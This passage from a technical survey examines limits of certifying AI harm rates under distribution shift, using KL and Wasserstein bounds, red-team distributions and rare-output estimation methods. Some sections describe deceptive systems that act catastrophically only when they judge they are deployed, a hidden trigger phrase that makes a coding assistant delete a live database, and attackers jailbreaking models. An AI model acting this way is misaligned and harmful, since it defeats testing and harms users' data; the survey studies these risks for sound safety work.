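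The paper contains worked examples but no experiments. In one, the input is a single number and the model is a line with slope w. The developer sorts the training and deployment inputs, matches them in order, and takes the average gap as ρ. The loss can then rise by at most ρ × |w|. This bound holds only for the two samples. Extending it to the full distributions requires a further statistical bound, which the paper does not provide.

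The general inequality is false as stated, because its proof keeps the distribution of right answers fixed while moving from one input to another. Under the first assumption, each input has the same right answer in training and deployment, but different inputs can have different right answers. Suppose the loss is the absolute error, the right answer is 0 for inputs below 0.5 and 1 for inputs above it, and a model always outputs 0. The input is always 0.49 in training and always 0.51 in deployment. All three assumptions hold, with ρ = 0.02 and L_f = 0, so the inequality implies that the loss does not increase, but the loss rises from 0 to 1.

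The same problem affects the coding assistant. An assistant that deletes old tables in response to every request is completely insensitive to its input, but it causes harm when the request concerns a live database.

The inequality holds if each input keeps its right answer as it moves, as in the straight-line example. Another way to make it hold is to assume that right answers change gradually from one input to the next and to add that rate of change to the bound. But this rate is a property of the tasks, so it cannot be calculated from the network's weights.

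### Training a network to be insensitive

The Wasserstein bound has one advantage for training. Its shift term contains L, which depends on the model, so a developer can reduce that term by changing the weights. Changing the weights does not affect the KL or chi-squared divergence between fixed task distributions.

This can work well for small networks. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers while limiting how much each layer could amplify its input. One had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and matched the 45% accuracy of an ordinary network whose bound was 7,618.8. It also kept more of its accuracy when the researchers altered the images to cause errors.

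The method did not scale to language models. Newhouse and colleagues trained 145-million-parameter transformers, the type of network used in current language models, on internet text. With a Lipschitz bound of 10, accuracy was 21.2%, compared with 39.4% for the unconstrained baseline. Relaxing the bound to 10¹¹⁰ raised accuracy to 36.5%, and matching the baseline required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. If the harm function had a Lipschitz constant that large, the ceiling would be vacuous for any Wasserstein distance above 10⁻²⁶⁴.

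The true constant may be far smaller. Computing it exactly is intractable for large networks, so Newhouse and colleagues combined separate limits for each layer into a bound that grows quickly with depth. Their model's internal values suggest that it operated far from this worst case. The largest value on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. This is encouraging for the model's stability, but a certificate can rely only on a proven bound.

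Another approach is to train directly against the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball. Zhu, Nemmour and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adversarially Robust Kernel Smoothing* that no exact and tractable version of this problem exists for deep networks. A standard approximation searches around each training example for an input whose loss is high even after subtracting a penalty for its distance from the example. The developer sets the size of the penalty in advance and gives up certifying a chosen radius for the ball.

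### Restricting the direction of the shift

The remaining option is to keep the same distance measure and exclude shifts that seem implausible. For the wine data, Gui and colleagues required the density ratio to rise in a known order, which they call an isotonic constraint. They prove that this gives the same worst case as replacing the harm function with the closest function that rises in that order, then finding the worst case without the constraint.

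Suppose the assistant's developers know that the density ratio depends only on the programming language and is higher for COBOL than for Python. If harmful tasks are equally rare in both languages, the replacement function is one in a million everywhere. The ceiling at 0.144 nats then falls from 1.7% to one in a million, the true rate. The constraint averages the harm over all tasks in a language, because the developers have assumed that no shift can single out the harmful ones.

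Gui and colleagues found similar gains in simulations with 20 input variables. Even with the right radius, the KL ball produced the widest prediction ranges of all the methods. The isotonic ranges met the 90% target and were nearly as narrow as those of a method given the true density ratio. They were also less sensitive to the choice of radius.

If the assumed order is wrong, the true harm rate can exceed the ceiling. Gui and colleagues bound the excess by multiplying how far the true density ratio departs from the order by how far the harm function does, then averaging the product under P. If either follows the order, there is no excess. In one simulation, the ranges still met the target even though their estimate of the density ratio had the wrong mathematical form.

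A more targeted violation could be much worse. If harmful tasks become more common within each language, the assistant's harm rate could reach 1.7%, despite a certified bound of one in a million.

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) restricts the shift to variables the user names. In its medical example, the rate at which doctors order a laboratory test may change, but the mix of patients may not. The method looks for the fraction f of the data on which the model does worst, while keeping the mix of patients the same. This caps the density ratio at 1/f, since selecting a fraction f of the data can make any case at most 1/f times as common.

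They tested the method on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model came from a hospital where doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients, compared with 23% at a second hospital with similar patients. The worst 39% of the first hospital's data also had a 23% ordering rate, which corresponds to a cap of about 2.6. The model was about as accurate at the second hospital as estimated for that subset.

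This result is much better than the one the KL ball gave for wine, but it concerns one pair of hospitals in the same network, and the researchers used the second hospital's ordering rate to choose the fraction. If the patients had differed too, the estimate would not have covered the change. Subbaswamy and colleagues also warn that data from an emergency department cannot show how a model will perform on events that occur only in intensive care.

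The method would be hard to extend to rare harms even if the named variables were the right ones. The variance of the estimate grows with the square of the cap, and the statistical models behind the estimate may smooth over small regions of high loss, making the worst case look too mild. The sepsis evaluation used 10,000 patients, and a sample of that size has a 1% chance of containing at least one one-in-a-million failure.

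## What must be known about deployment before training?

To use a KL bound, a developer needs a value for KL(Q||P), which isn't available during training. The coding assistant's developers can keep collecting tasks from P, but Q does not exist until customers start using the product. Until then, the developers have to assume a radius and hope that deployment stays within it. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* describes choosing a plausible radius as one of the biggest challenges in putting such worst-case methods into practice.

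The developers could estimate the divergence by giving the assistant to a few hundred customers in a trial release and recording their tasks. But without further assumptions, no number of recorded tasks can establish an upper bound on the divergence.

### Why samples cannot limit the divergence

Suppose the developers record N deployment tasks, and suppose that P never produces some kind of task, such as one in a programming language invented after training ended. Now compare two possible deployment distributions. One is Q. The other, Q′, replaces a small share of Q with tasks in the new language:

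Q′ = (1 − 1/(10N)) × Q + (1/(10N)) × (tasks in the new language)

KL(Q′||P) is infinite, because Q′ gives positive probability to tasks outside the support of P. But the chance that N tasks from Q′ include none in the new language is

(1 − 1/(10N))^N ≥ 0.9,

and in that case they look exactly like N tasks from Q.

Suppose a procedure uses recorded tasks to compute an upper limit on the divergence, and the limit must be correct at least 95% of the time for every deployment distribution. Under Q′ the only correct limit is infinity, so the procedure can give a finite limit at most 5% of the time. At least 90% of the time, a sample from Q′ is a typical sample from Q. The procedure can therefore give a finite limit under Q at most 0.05/0.9 = 5.6% of the time, even if Q equals P and the true divergence is zero. Collecting more data does not help, because the same argument works for a larger N if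 the hidden share is made smaller.

Assuming that Q stays inside the support of P does not help either. A sample of 1,000 recorded tasks will probably miss a type of task that makes up one in 10,000 of Q, yet that type adds one nat to the KL divergence if its density ratio is about e^10,000. Such a large ratio is less implausible than it seems for long documents, because the probability of a text is a product over thousands of words.

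This is a weakness of the KL divergence more than a sign of danger. If tasks that P could not have produced make up a hidden share of 1/(10N), they can add at most that much to the harm rate, or 0.01% for 1,000 recorded tasks. A developer could count all such tasks as harmful and apply a bound only to the others. If none appear among the N recorded tasks, their share is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Reducing that limit to one in a million takes three million recorded tasks, and someone has to recognise which ones P could not have produced. With that many deployment tasks, a developer could instead run the harm detector on the assistant's actions and estimate q directly.

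### Certifying that a shift is large

Samples also limit how large a divergence a developer can prove. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove that, even with perfect knowledge of Q, no method can reliably certify a KL divergence above ln N from N samples of P unless it assumes something about the distributions.

Their proof also uses a mixture, replacing a share 1/N of P with Q. The density ratio between Q and the mixture never exceeds N, so their divergence is at most ln N. But N samples from the mixture have at least a one-in-four chance of all coming from the original P. If a method's lower limits are correct 99% of the time for every pair of distributions, those it computes from N samples of P must therefore stay below ln N at least 96% of the time, however large the true divergence between P and Q is. *Wasserstein Dependency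 Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives a version for the more realistic case where both distributions are known only from samples.

McAllester and Stratos trace the difficulty to the Donsker-Varadhan inequality, which also gives the KL bound. The inequality's ln Z(t) term averages an exponential, and cases too rare to appear in the sample can dominate that average. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in a published proof that a neural-network estimator of information needed only a moderate number of samples.

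This theorem matters less for safety bounds than the mixture argument above, because a safety bound needs an upper limit on the divergence, and a lower limit is useful only as a warning that the divergence is too large. With a million training tasks, ln N is 13.8 nats, which is about where the KL bound for the coding assistant becomes vacuous, so a lower limit that could reach that value would be enough. McAllester and Stratos also allow for estimators that have no guarantee or that make assumptions about the distributions.

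### What unlabelled tasks leave open

Even an exact distance between the inputs would not determine the right answers in deployment. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, study a learner that has labelled examples from P and unlabelled examples from Q, as many of each as it wants. They consider covariate shift and two other assumptions:

- Similar inputs: the regions where two of the available models can disagree have nearly the same probability under P and Q.
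- Low joint error: some available model does well on both distributions.

Similar inputs and low joint error are together enough for successful learning, even with an algorithm that ignores the deployment data. Covariate shift combined with only one of them is not enough. With either combination, for any learner and any sample size, there are correct labels for which the learner has at least a 50% chance of getting at least half of the deployment inputs wrong, which is about the error rate of flipping a coin.

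A simple example without assuming low joint error uses many evenly spaced points on a line, numbered in order. Training uses only the odd points, all labeled 0, and deployment uses only the even points. Each available model has a cutoff and predicts 1 below it and 0 above it. The points are so close together that every interval contains nearly the same share of the odd points as of the even points, so the training and deployment inputs count as similar. No point occurs in both distributions, so none changes its label, and covariate shift also holds. But the even points might all be labeled 0 or all be labeled 1, and the learner's data are the same either way. Whatever the learner predicts, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%.

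In the earlier example of clearing out old tables, the odd points would be the safe requests in training and the even points almost identical requests in deployment.

Ben-David and colleagues note that the phenomenon persists even when training and deployment share points, if each point that was previously missing has only a tiny probability in training. The density ratios are then finite, but a learner would need an enormous sample to see the points that matter.

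They also show that importance reweighting can make a model worse. Suppose a model predicts 1 below a cutoff and 0 above it. Training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the right answer is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 elsewhere. Deployment uses only inputs above 0.9. Ordinary training puts the cutoff at 0.7, which gets 10% of training inputs wrong and every deployment input wrong. Reweighting counts only the training inputs above 0.9, so it moves the cutoff to 1 and makes no errors in deployment. Now suppose the right answer above 0.9 is 0 in deployment, though it was 1 in training. Ordinary training is then always right in deployment, and reweighting is always wrong. The learner has the same data in both cases, so the data can't show whether reweighting will help. This version of the example breaks the covariate shift assumption, but splitting the inputs above 0.9 into odd and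 even points restores it.

Later work has not removed the need to know something about the correct answers in deployment. Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, give a counterexample showing that low training error does not guarantee low deployment error, even when a neural network learns features with the same distribution in both settings. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, find that even under very strong assumptions, the required number of examples grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings in which most of these examples can be unlabelled deployment data, which are often easy to collect.

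*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that output a set of possible answers. If both inputs and answers may change freely, unlabelled deployment inputs show how the inputs have changed, but certifying how often the sets contain the right answer for each class requires an audit of labelled deployment data. For a coding assistant, that audit could begin only after customers had started to use it.

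### Deployment depends on the model

The discussion above treats Q as unknown but fixed. But Q also depends on which model the developers release, because people respond to the model. The Alignment Research Center points out that users may explore inputs that a red team, a group of testers paid to provoke failures, never tried. Some users will deliberately search for harmful inputs and will have more resources than the red team had, and people often jailbreak AI systems soon after release.

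Suppose that 99% of the coding assistant's deployment tasks follow P and the other 1% come from attackers. The attackers always find a task on which the assistant does harm, and they use the harmful tasks in the same relative proportions as P. With p at one in a million, the deployment harm rate is 1% and the KL divergence is 0.082 nats. The developers then reduce p to one in a billion, but the attackers search harder and still succeed. The harm rate stays at 1%, while the divergence rises to 0.151 nats because the harmful tasks are now rarer in training. If the developers kept their old radius of 0.082 nats, the bound would certify a harm rate of at most 0.56%, which would be false.

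Real attackers eventually give up, so reducing p will often reduce q too. But how much q falls depends on the attackers' skill and persistence, and training data contain little information about either.

The assistant's own actions also change Q. An agent that deletes a configuration file early in a task has to do the rest of its work in a broken project. Training on a reward changes Q further, because it changes which actions the agent takes and therefore which situations it meets. In machine learning, "performative prediction" refers to problems in which a model changes the distribution it has to predict.

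A bound is much harder to train on when the deployment distribution Q depends on the model. Certifying one finished model requires only one Q, but an optimiser compares many candidate models, each with its own Q. Developers would have to predict how customers and attackers would respond to assistants they never release.

The Alignment Research Center also considers a system that avoids catastrophic actions whenever it suspects it is in training. Such a system would do harm mainly on tasks that look like deployment, which have the highest density ratios. The shift could then come close to the worst case in the KL ball, even though nobody designed the deployment tasks to cause harm. A deceptive system would probably still misjudge its situation occasionally, so p would be small but not zero.

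### Building a wider test distribution

If developers cannot predict Q, they might test the model on a distribution wide enough to include whatever inputs occur in deployment. The Alignment Research Center has two rough ideas for constructing such a distribution.

The simplest approach is to add noise to the training inputs. With enough noise, every possible input has some probability of appearing, including any catastrophic ones. The organisation acknowledges that the catastrophic inputs found this way may be unrealistic and may be only a small fraction of those that matter in practice, though making a system safer on random inputs might still help.

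The KL divergence shows how little a guarantee would gain from pure noise. Take requests of 1,000 characters, using the 95 printable characters on a keyboard. If ordinary English carries about one bit of information per character, real requests lie about

1,000 × (ln 95 − ln 2) = 3,861 nats

from random strings. The KL bound at that distance is vacuous unless the harm rate on random strings is below about 10⁻¹⁶⁷⁷.

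The other idea is to treat the red team as a distribution over inputs. Its members might use other AI systems to modify training inputs or write new ones, and any such process that involves random choices defines a distribution. Developers can then ask how likely the process is to produce a catastrophic input, even if it has never produced one. Suppose it generates each input with at least a thousandth of its probability under the deployment distribution Q. The density ratio is then at most 1,000, so if the harm rate is one in a billion under the red team's process, it is at most one in a million in deployment. Measuring a rate that low would take far more samples than a red team can produce, so the Alignment Research Center works on estimating it from the network's internal structure.

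Its own counterexample concerns a deceptive system that expects a particular input in deployment and plans to act catastrophically when it appears. If the testers don't know about the input, or cannot construct it, they cannot find out what the system will do. The input might be the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the system expects someone to solve after its release. The system does not need to know the solution in advance, because it only has to recognise a correct one. If the solution is 256 bits long, a random guess is right about once in 10⁷⁷ attempts, so neither noise nor a red team would find it.

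The Alignment Research Center hopes to handle such cases by understanding the input distribution as well as the system does. The estimate of catastrophic risk would then have to reflect any knowledge the system has about its future inputs. This would remove the counterexample, but it requires extracting that knowledge from the system, which is an unsolved problem.

### Asking how large a shift would be needed

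Developers can avoid choosing a radius by estimating the smallest shift that pushes harm past a tolerated rate, which *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* calls the system's stability. The estimate requires only data from P.

Suppose the developers test the assistant on ten million tasks from P and observe no harm. The paper's estimator applies the stability formula directly to the observed results, and here it gives infinity, because no reweighting of ten million harmless tasks produces any harm. A cautious developer would instead use the 95% upper limit on p, which is about 3 in ten million. The smallest divergence that could then raise the harm rate to 1% is

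0.01 × ln(0.01/0.0000003) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.9999997) = 0.094 nats.

With 95% confidence, any shift smaller than 0.094 nats keeps the harm rate below 1%. The move from 1% to 10% COBOL is a shift of 0.144 nats, so the tests do not cover it. Covering it would require an assistant with a training harm rate of about one in a billion, which has a stability of 0.151 nats. Showing that the rate is that low would take about three billion tests without a failure.

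Stability is harder to estimate for costs that have no maximum. The paper studies costs with tails like those of a gamma distribution, a family that includes the exponential. If the limit on the average cost is at most twice its current value, the estimation error shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, so four times the data halves the error. If the limit is k times the current average, with k above 2, the error shrinks only like n^(−1/k), ignoring logarithmic factors. At k = 10, halving the error takes about a thousand times as much data. If the tails may also fall off at different speeds, the rate worsens to 1/log n, and halving the error requires squaring the sample size. The paper proves that no estimator can avoid these rates. They do not apply directly to yes-or-no harm, where the difficulty is that rare failures may not appear in the sample.

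A stability figure is most useful for comparing designs, because a developer can rank two systems without an estimate of Q. In one of the paper's examples, two classifiers that predicted which people use healthcare services were almost equally accurate on 2015 data, but their accuracy diverged in later years. Across the paper's experiments, the most stable designs continued to perform well under a range of real and simulated shifts.

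To decide whether one system is safe enough, a developer still has to compare its stability with the shifts that might occur. *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts* (Spini, 2021) suggests a way to do this for policy experiments. The method finds the smallest KL shift in participants' characteristics that would overturn a finding, then compares it with differences between real populations. Spini applied it to an experiment that gave health insurance to low-income people in Oregon, who were older and in poorer health than the national average. Of the effects considered, the effect on outpatient visits was the hardest to overturn. The method's estimation error shrinks like 1/√n under mild conditions, perhaps because a finding about an average effect depends less on rare extremes than a safety limit does.

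Census data for other states include some of the characteristics in the Oregon data but not health status, so the comparison cannot include every characteristic. Similarly, the assistant's developers could compare the programming languages that two groups of customers use, but might have no record of which requests concern a live database. By the data processing inequality, a divergence calculated from languages alone can understate the full divergence but not overstate it. Both methods also assume that the support of P contains the support of Q, so they do not cover new kinds of task.

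### Bounding errors with unlabelled deployment data

Another approach is to wait for deployment inputs and use them without labels. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original model on training inputs and disagree with it on deployment inputs. The disagreement discrepancy is the rate at which the two classifiers disagree on deployment inputs minus the rate on training inputs.

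If the critic always gave the right answer, the discrepancy would be exactly the increase in the model's error rate. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the discrepancy for the right answers is no larger than the one their trained critic achieves. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error under Q ≤ observed training error + observed discrepancy + √((n_P + 4n_Q) × ln(1/δ) / (2 × n_P × n_Q)),

where n_P and n_Q are the numbers of training and deployment examples. The critic is a simple function of the model's own features or outputs. The assumption therefore amounts to saying that if no simple rule fits the training data and implies a high error in deployment, the error is probably not high.

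Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets, including satellite pictures and medical scans, with δ = 0.01. With a critic that used the model's outputs, the bound held in 98.9% of cases and differed from the true error by 15 percentage points on average. A critic with access to all the model's features gave a bound that always held but was off by 28 points. Four earlier methods, which estimate the error without bounding it, were off by 7 to 11 points, but the true error was no higher than their estimates in only 12% to 30% of cases.

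These results exclude models trained to have features that look the same in training and deployment. For those models, the bound based on outputs held in only 75% of cases. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted this problem. A critic with a large discrepancy can distinguish training inputs from deployment inputs, so training that hides this difference also keeps every critic's discrepancy small, but it need not reduce the model's true error. The bound is therefore a much more reliable certificate for a model trained in the ordinary way than for one whose training effectively pushed the discrepancy down.

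The method also cannot certify very low harm rates. Even with unlimited training data, reducing the square-root term to one in a million at δ = 0.01 would take 2.3 trillion deployment inputs. The assumption also requires that deployment not be adversarial. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that nobody chooses the deployment distribution or the right answers to make a particular model fail. This is reasonable for a model that classifies satellite pictures, but not for a coding assistant that people are trying to jailbreak.

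Later tests have weakened the claim that the bound almost always holds. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, show that when there are more than two classes, the loss used to train the critic can fail to find the largest discrepancy, even with unlimited data. The resulting bound is too tight and may be false. They propose a loss without this flaw, which found the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. With either loss, however, the bounds failed more often than δ allows when δ was small. Rosenfeld and Garg did not see this in their own check, but they left out the models trained to hide the shift, which the replication included.

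Marchant and colleagues also altered up to half of the deployment images to make the true error exceed the bound by as much as possible. The new loss yielded the largest discrepancy more often than the older ones did. However, the researchers warn that the assumptions behind such bounds may fail in practice. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to delete a table, the old and new losses are equivalent, so the new one offers no extra protection.

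*ODD* (2025) addresses the opposite problem, that the bound can be too pessimistic. There is little reason for the critic to disagree with the model where training and deployment inputs overlap, so the method discourages disagreement there. In experiments with artificial two-dimensional data, this gave tighter bounds when the overlap was large.

If covariate shift holds, reweighting can also use unlabelled data to estimate error. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) extends this to cases where past decisions determined which outcomes were recorded, much as developers may learn of a harmful action only if someone investigates it. On intensive-care records, its estimates followed the true error more closely than those from methods that corrected only for the shift or only for the unrecorded outcomes.

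For language models, the observed inputs may not capture the change that matters. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested a standard correction for observed shift on mathematics problems that had been altered to use new numbers or to require different reasoning. The corrected performance estimates were too optimistic for both kinds of problem, and more so when the reasoning had changed. The paper's own bound allows for unobserved differences and can reach the true performance, but the user has to choose how strong those differences might be.

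## Can rare failures be measured well enough to enter a bound?

A KL bound needs the training harm rate p as well as the divergence. Rare failures make p hard to estimate, though p looks easier to measure than the divergence because the developers can draw as many tasks from P as their budget allows. A typical round of testing finds no failures, and that result is hard to turn into a harm rate.

### What clean tests establish

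Suppose the coding assistant handles N independent tasks from P and the harm detector flags none of them. If the true harm rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^N, or roughly exp(−N × p). It drops below 5% once N × p exceeds ln 20, or about 3. So N clean tests show with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/N, a result known as the rule of three. After a million clean tests, the 95% upper bound on p is about three in a million. An assistant that fails on one task in a million would pass all million tests 37% of the time.

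Putting this limit into the exact KL bound gives the ceilings in the table below. The last column is based instead on the assumption that no task is more than 1,000 times as likely in deployment as in training.

| Clean tests | 95% limit on p | Highest q at 0.1 nats | Highest q at 1 nat | Highest q with the cap of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 5.2% | 27% | vacuous |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 1.35% | 10.5% | 0.3% |
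| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 0.73% | 6.3% | 0.0003% |

The KL ceilings change little when p changes, so measuring rare failures more accurately is most useful to developers who can already make strong assumptions about deployment.

As with the stability estimate, a developer has to enter this limit into the bound rather than the observed failure rate of zero, because entering zero would certify the assistant as perfectly safe.

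The 95% figure also assumes that the developers test one finished model once. Suppose they retrain after each failed round and test again on a million new tasks, but the harm rate stays at three in a million. Each round has a 5% chance of showing no harm, so the chance of at least one such round in ten is 40%. If the developers stop at the first round that shows no harm, the limit they report no longer has 95% confidence.

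### Failures that depend on a rare cue

Some failures are too rare for any feasible number of tests to detect reliably. Suppose the assistant deletes the live database whenever a task contains a certain phrase, and behaves well otherwise. If the phrase occurs in one in ten billion training tasks, the assistant has a 99.99% chance of passing a million tests drawn at random from those tasks.

Training is unlikely to remove this behaviour. On every task without the phrase, the assistant gives the same answers as a harmless one, so both have the same training loss and gradient descent does not favour the harmless one. Even training on all of P would hardly help, because the deletions would add only one part in ten billion to the average harm.

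If the phrase then spreads online and appears in 1% of deployment tasks, the harm rate is 1% and the KL divergence is 0.174 nats. The bound still holds, because after a million tests without a failure it allows a harm rate of up to 2.2% at that divergence. But developers who have never seen the phrase have no reason to choose a KL radius that large.

A rare failure can also matter without any shift, because deployment is so large. In an example from *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, a chat model is likely to give in to a forbidden request on only one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably miss the problem, while a deployment of ten billion would include about a hundred such prompts.

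The Alignment Research Center argues that even a rough estimate of how often a system would act catastrophically can reveal that it is deceptive. Catastrophic actions are complex, so a benign system should almost never take one by chance. A deceptive system that occasionally mistakes a test for a real opportunity would take them far more often. Suppose a detector flags an action only when it is extreme in 20 specific ways at once, each with an independent chance of 1 in 100. All 20 would occur together with probability 10⁻⁴⁰, so any estimate well above that would be a warning.

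This argument depends on a detector with very few false alarms. The Center's default plan is to use a weaker, trusted AI system as the detector, giving it extra time and letting it question the stronger system. If the detector wrongly flags some harmless actions more often than a deceptive system slips up, the estimate cannot be used to distinguish a deceptive system from one that isn't.

### Importance sampling

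The standard way to measure a rare event is to sample so that it occurs more often, then correct for the change. Importance sampling does this by drawing tasks from another distribution, G, instead of P and weighting each result by P(x)/G(x). Importance reweighting makes the same kind of correction during training.

Suppose G makes the tasks on which the assistant causes harm 10,000 times as common, raising their share from one in a million to 1%. Ten thousand tests drawn from G then produce about 100 failures, each with a weight of 1/10,000. The estimated failure rate is one in a million, with a standard error of about 10% of that rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million tests to be equally precise.

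Importance sampling only works if G produces failing inputs, and such a G is hard to find. If G never produces the phrase that triggers the deletions, the estimate is zero, and nothing in the results shows that a failure was missed.

### Modelling the activations

The Alignment Research Center wants estimates that do not require a failing input. It treats the model and the detector as one network and describes the activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, with a probability distribution. Starting from the input distribution, the method approximates each layer's distribution from the previous layer's. The last layer's distribution gives the estimated probability that the detector fires.

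The simplest version models every distribution as Gaussian. The next layer usually makes Gaussian activations non-Gaussian, so the method replaces the result with the Gaussian that has the same means and covariances. This is the closest Gaussian in KL divergence.

The closest Gaussian in KL terms can give a badly wrong probability for rare events. Suppose a layer squares a standard normal input and the detector fires when the result exceeds 25. The true probability of this is about one in 1.7 million. The closest Gaussian, which has the correct mean of 1 and variance of 2, gives a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁴.

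The Center recognises this weakness in a more elaborate version, which describes activations as sums of independent features. Because the KL divergence is an average, a "lethality" feature that matters only in catastrophes might contribute almost nothing to the fit and be left out. Finding a measure of fit that is more sensitive to catastrophes is an open problem.

The Center also considers the layer-by-layer framework fundamentally flawed, for two reasons. One is that it discards information about how earlier layers computed their results. For example, a first layer might compute a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and a second layer might compute it again and check that the answers match. They always do, but a method that cannot follow the function treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

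The other objection is to using probability distributions over activations at all. If the distribution includes combinations of activations that no input can produce, the estimate will be wrong for networks that check their own consistency. If the distribution excludes them, it corresponds to some distribution of real inputs, and the estimate can be above zero only when a failing input exists, which may be computationally infeasible to determine. For a function that is equally likely to fail on none of its N possible inputs or on exactly one, 1/(2N) is a reasonable estimate, but a method limited to real inputs would generally have to estimate zero. The Center suggests tracking summary properties such as means and variances instead, without requiring that any distribution have them.

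In September 2024, the Center reported that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling in experiments.

### Tests on small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024) provide the Center's first benchmark for these methods in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight artificial input distributions, such as strings of random Spanish tokens. The methods had to estimate how often a model would rank a particular token first as its next output. Wu and Hilton chose tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they measured with 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

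Two of the methods used importance sampling. One changed the probability of each input token separately, using gradients to find which tokens made the target token more likely. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, sampling from P multiplied by an exponential of the target token's score. This is the same exponential tilt that produces the worst distribution in a KL ball, with the token's score in place of the harm function.

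The main alternative, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, split each final activation into two uncorrelated parts, then recombined parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This produced 4.3 billion artificial activations from 65,536 real ones without searching for a failing input.

Both importance sampling methods were more accurate than Quadratic Logit Decomposition. Of the two, the random walk did better on the larger models, perhaps because those models depend more on interactions between tokens. Fitting a Gaussian to the gap between the target's score and the highest score was barely better than a constant guess.

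Wu and Hilton still prefer to develop the alternatives because of how the estimates could be used in training. A developer could try to make a model safer by adjusting it to lower its estimated failure probability. With importance sampling, this means finding failing inputs and training on them, which is ordinary adversarial training. A method that needs no failing inputs might reduce failures that no search would find. Their theoretical example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but estimating the hash's probability is easy if one treats the output as random.

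The ranking of the methods depends on the scoring rule. Wu and Hilton's measure becomes infinite when an estimate is zero, as many were, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer who needs an estimate would not have. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) designed a score that stays finite at zero and repeated the comparison on the same models. Both importance sampling methods often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition tended to overestimate.

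Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that splits a rare event into stages with successively higher thresholds. If one in ten activations passes the threshold at each of six stages, the rare event has a probability of one in a million. At each stage, the method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token, copies them and varies the copies. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the method beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better when underestimates counted much more.

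The tendency to overestimate is an advantage for a safety bound. When p is one in a million, an estimate ten times too high raises the KL ceiling at 0.1 nats only from 1.2% to 1.6%, whereas an estimate of zero produces a false guarantee. But neither method gives a confidence limit, as the rule of three does. The staged method samples from a fitted distribution of activations, and Parulekar and Liu trace some of its large underestimates to the tails of that distribution.

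By 2026, researchers had extended this work but had not yet produced a certificate for a deployed assistant. Parulekar and Liu describe a method that outperforms sampling on wide random networks by calculation alone, but those networks are untrained and have Gaussian inputs. Another method estimates how often a language model gives a harmful full response to a fixed prompt, using importance sampling from a version of the model steered towards harm. This covers more realistic behaviour than a single token, but it doesn't search for rare prompts.

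### Forecasting from near misses

A test can measure how likely a model is to fail on a query, as well as whether it did. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, measures the probability that each query produces a harmful output. This "elicitation probability" is the harm function h(x). A query with a probability of one in 10,000 and a query with a probability of one in a billion will both almost always produce harmless answers, but the first is 100,000 times as likely to produce a harmful one.

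The method forecasts how high h gets among queries too rare to appear in the test set. It converts each probability h to the score −ln(−ln h), fits a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of their rarity, and extends the line to rarer queries. For example, if one query in 100 has an h of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has an h of at least one in 10,000, then −ln h falls by a third when queries become ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, one query in 10,000 has an h of at least 0.2%, and one in 100,000 has an h of at least 1.7%.

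Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all settings for this task, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Forecasts also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where they varied the system prompts instead of the requests.

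These forecasts could supply estimates of the highest values of h, which a KL bound depends on heavily. But Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast also fails if the test set lacks the most dangerous kind of query, such as one containing the phrase that triggers deletions, because the near misses then provide no information about it.

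### Training the model to be forecastable

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, from May 2026, found this problem with real prompts. On user prompts marked as toxic, the method of Jones and colleagues underestimated the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word for all eleven models tested. A better forecasting formula cannot help if a model's behaviour on common prompts is little guide to its behaviour on rare ones, so the paper changes the model instead.

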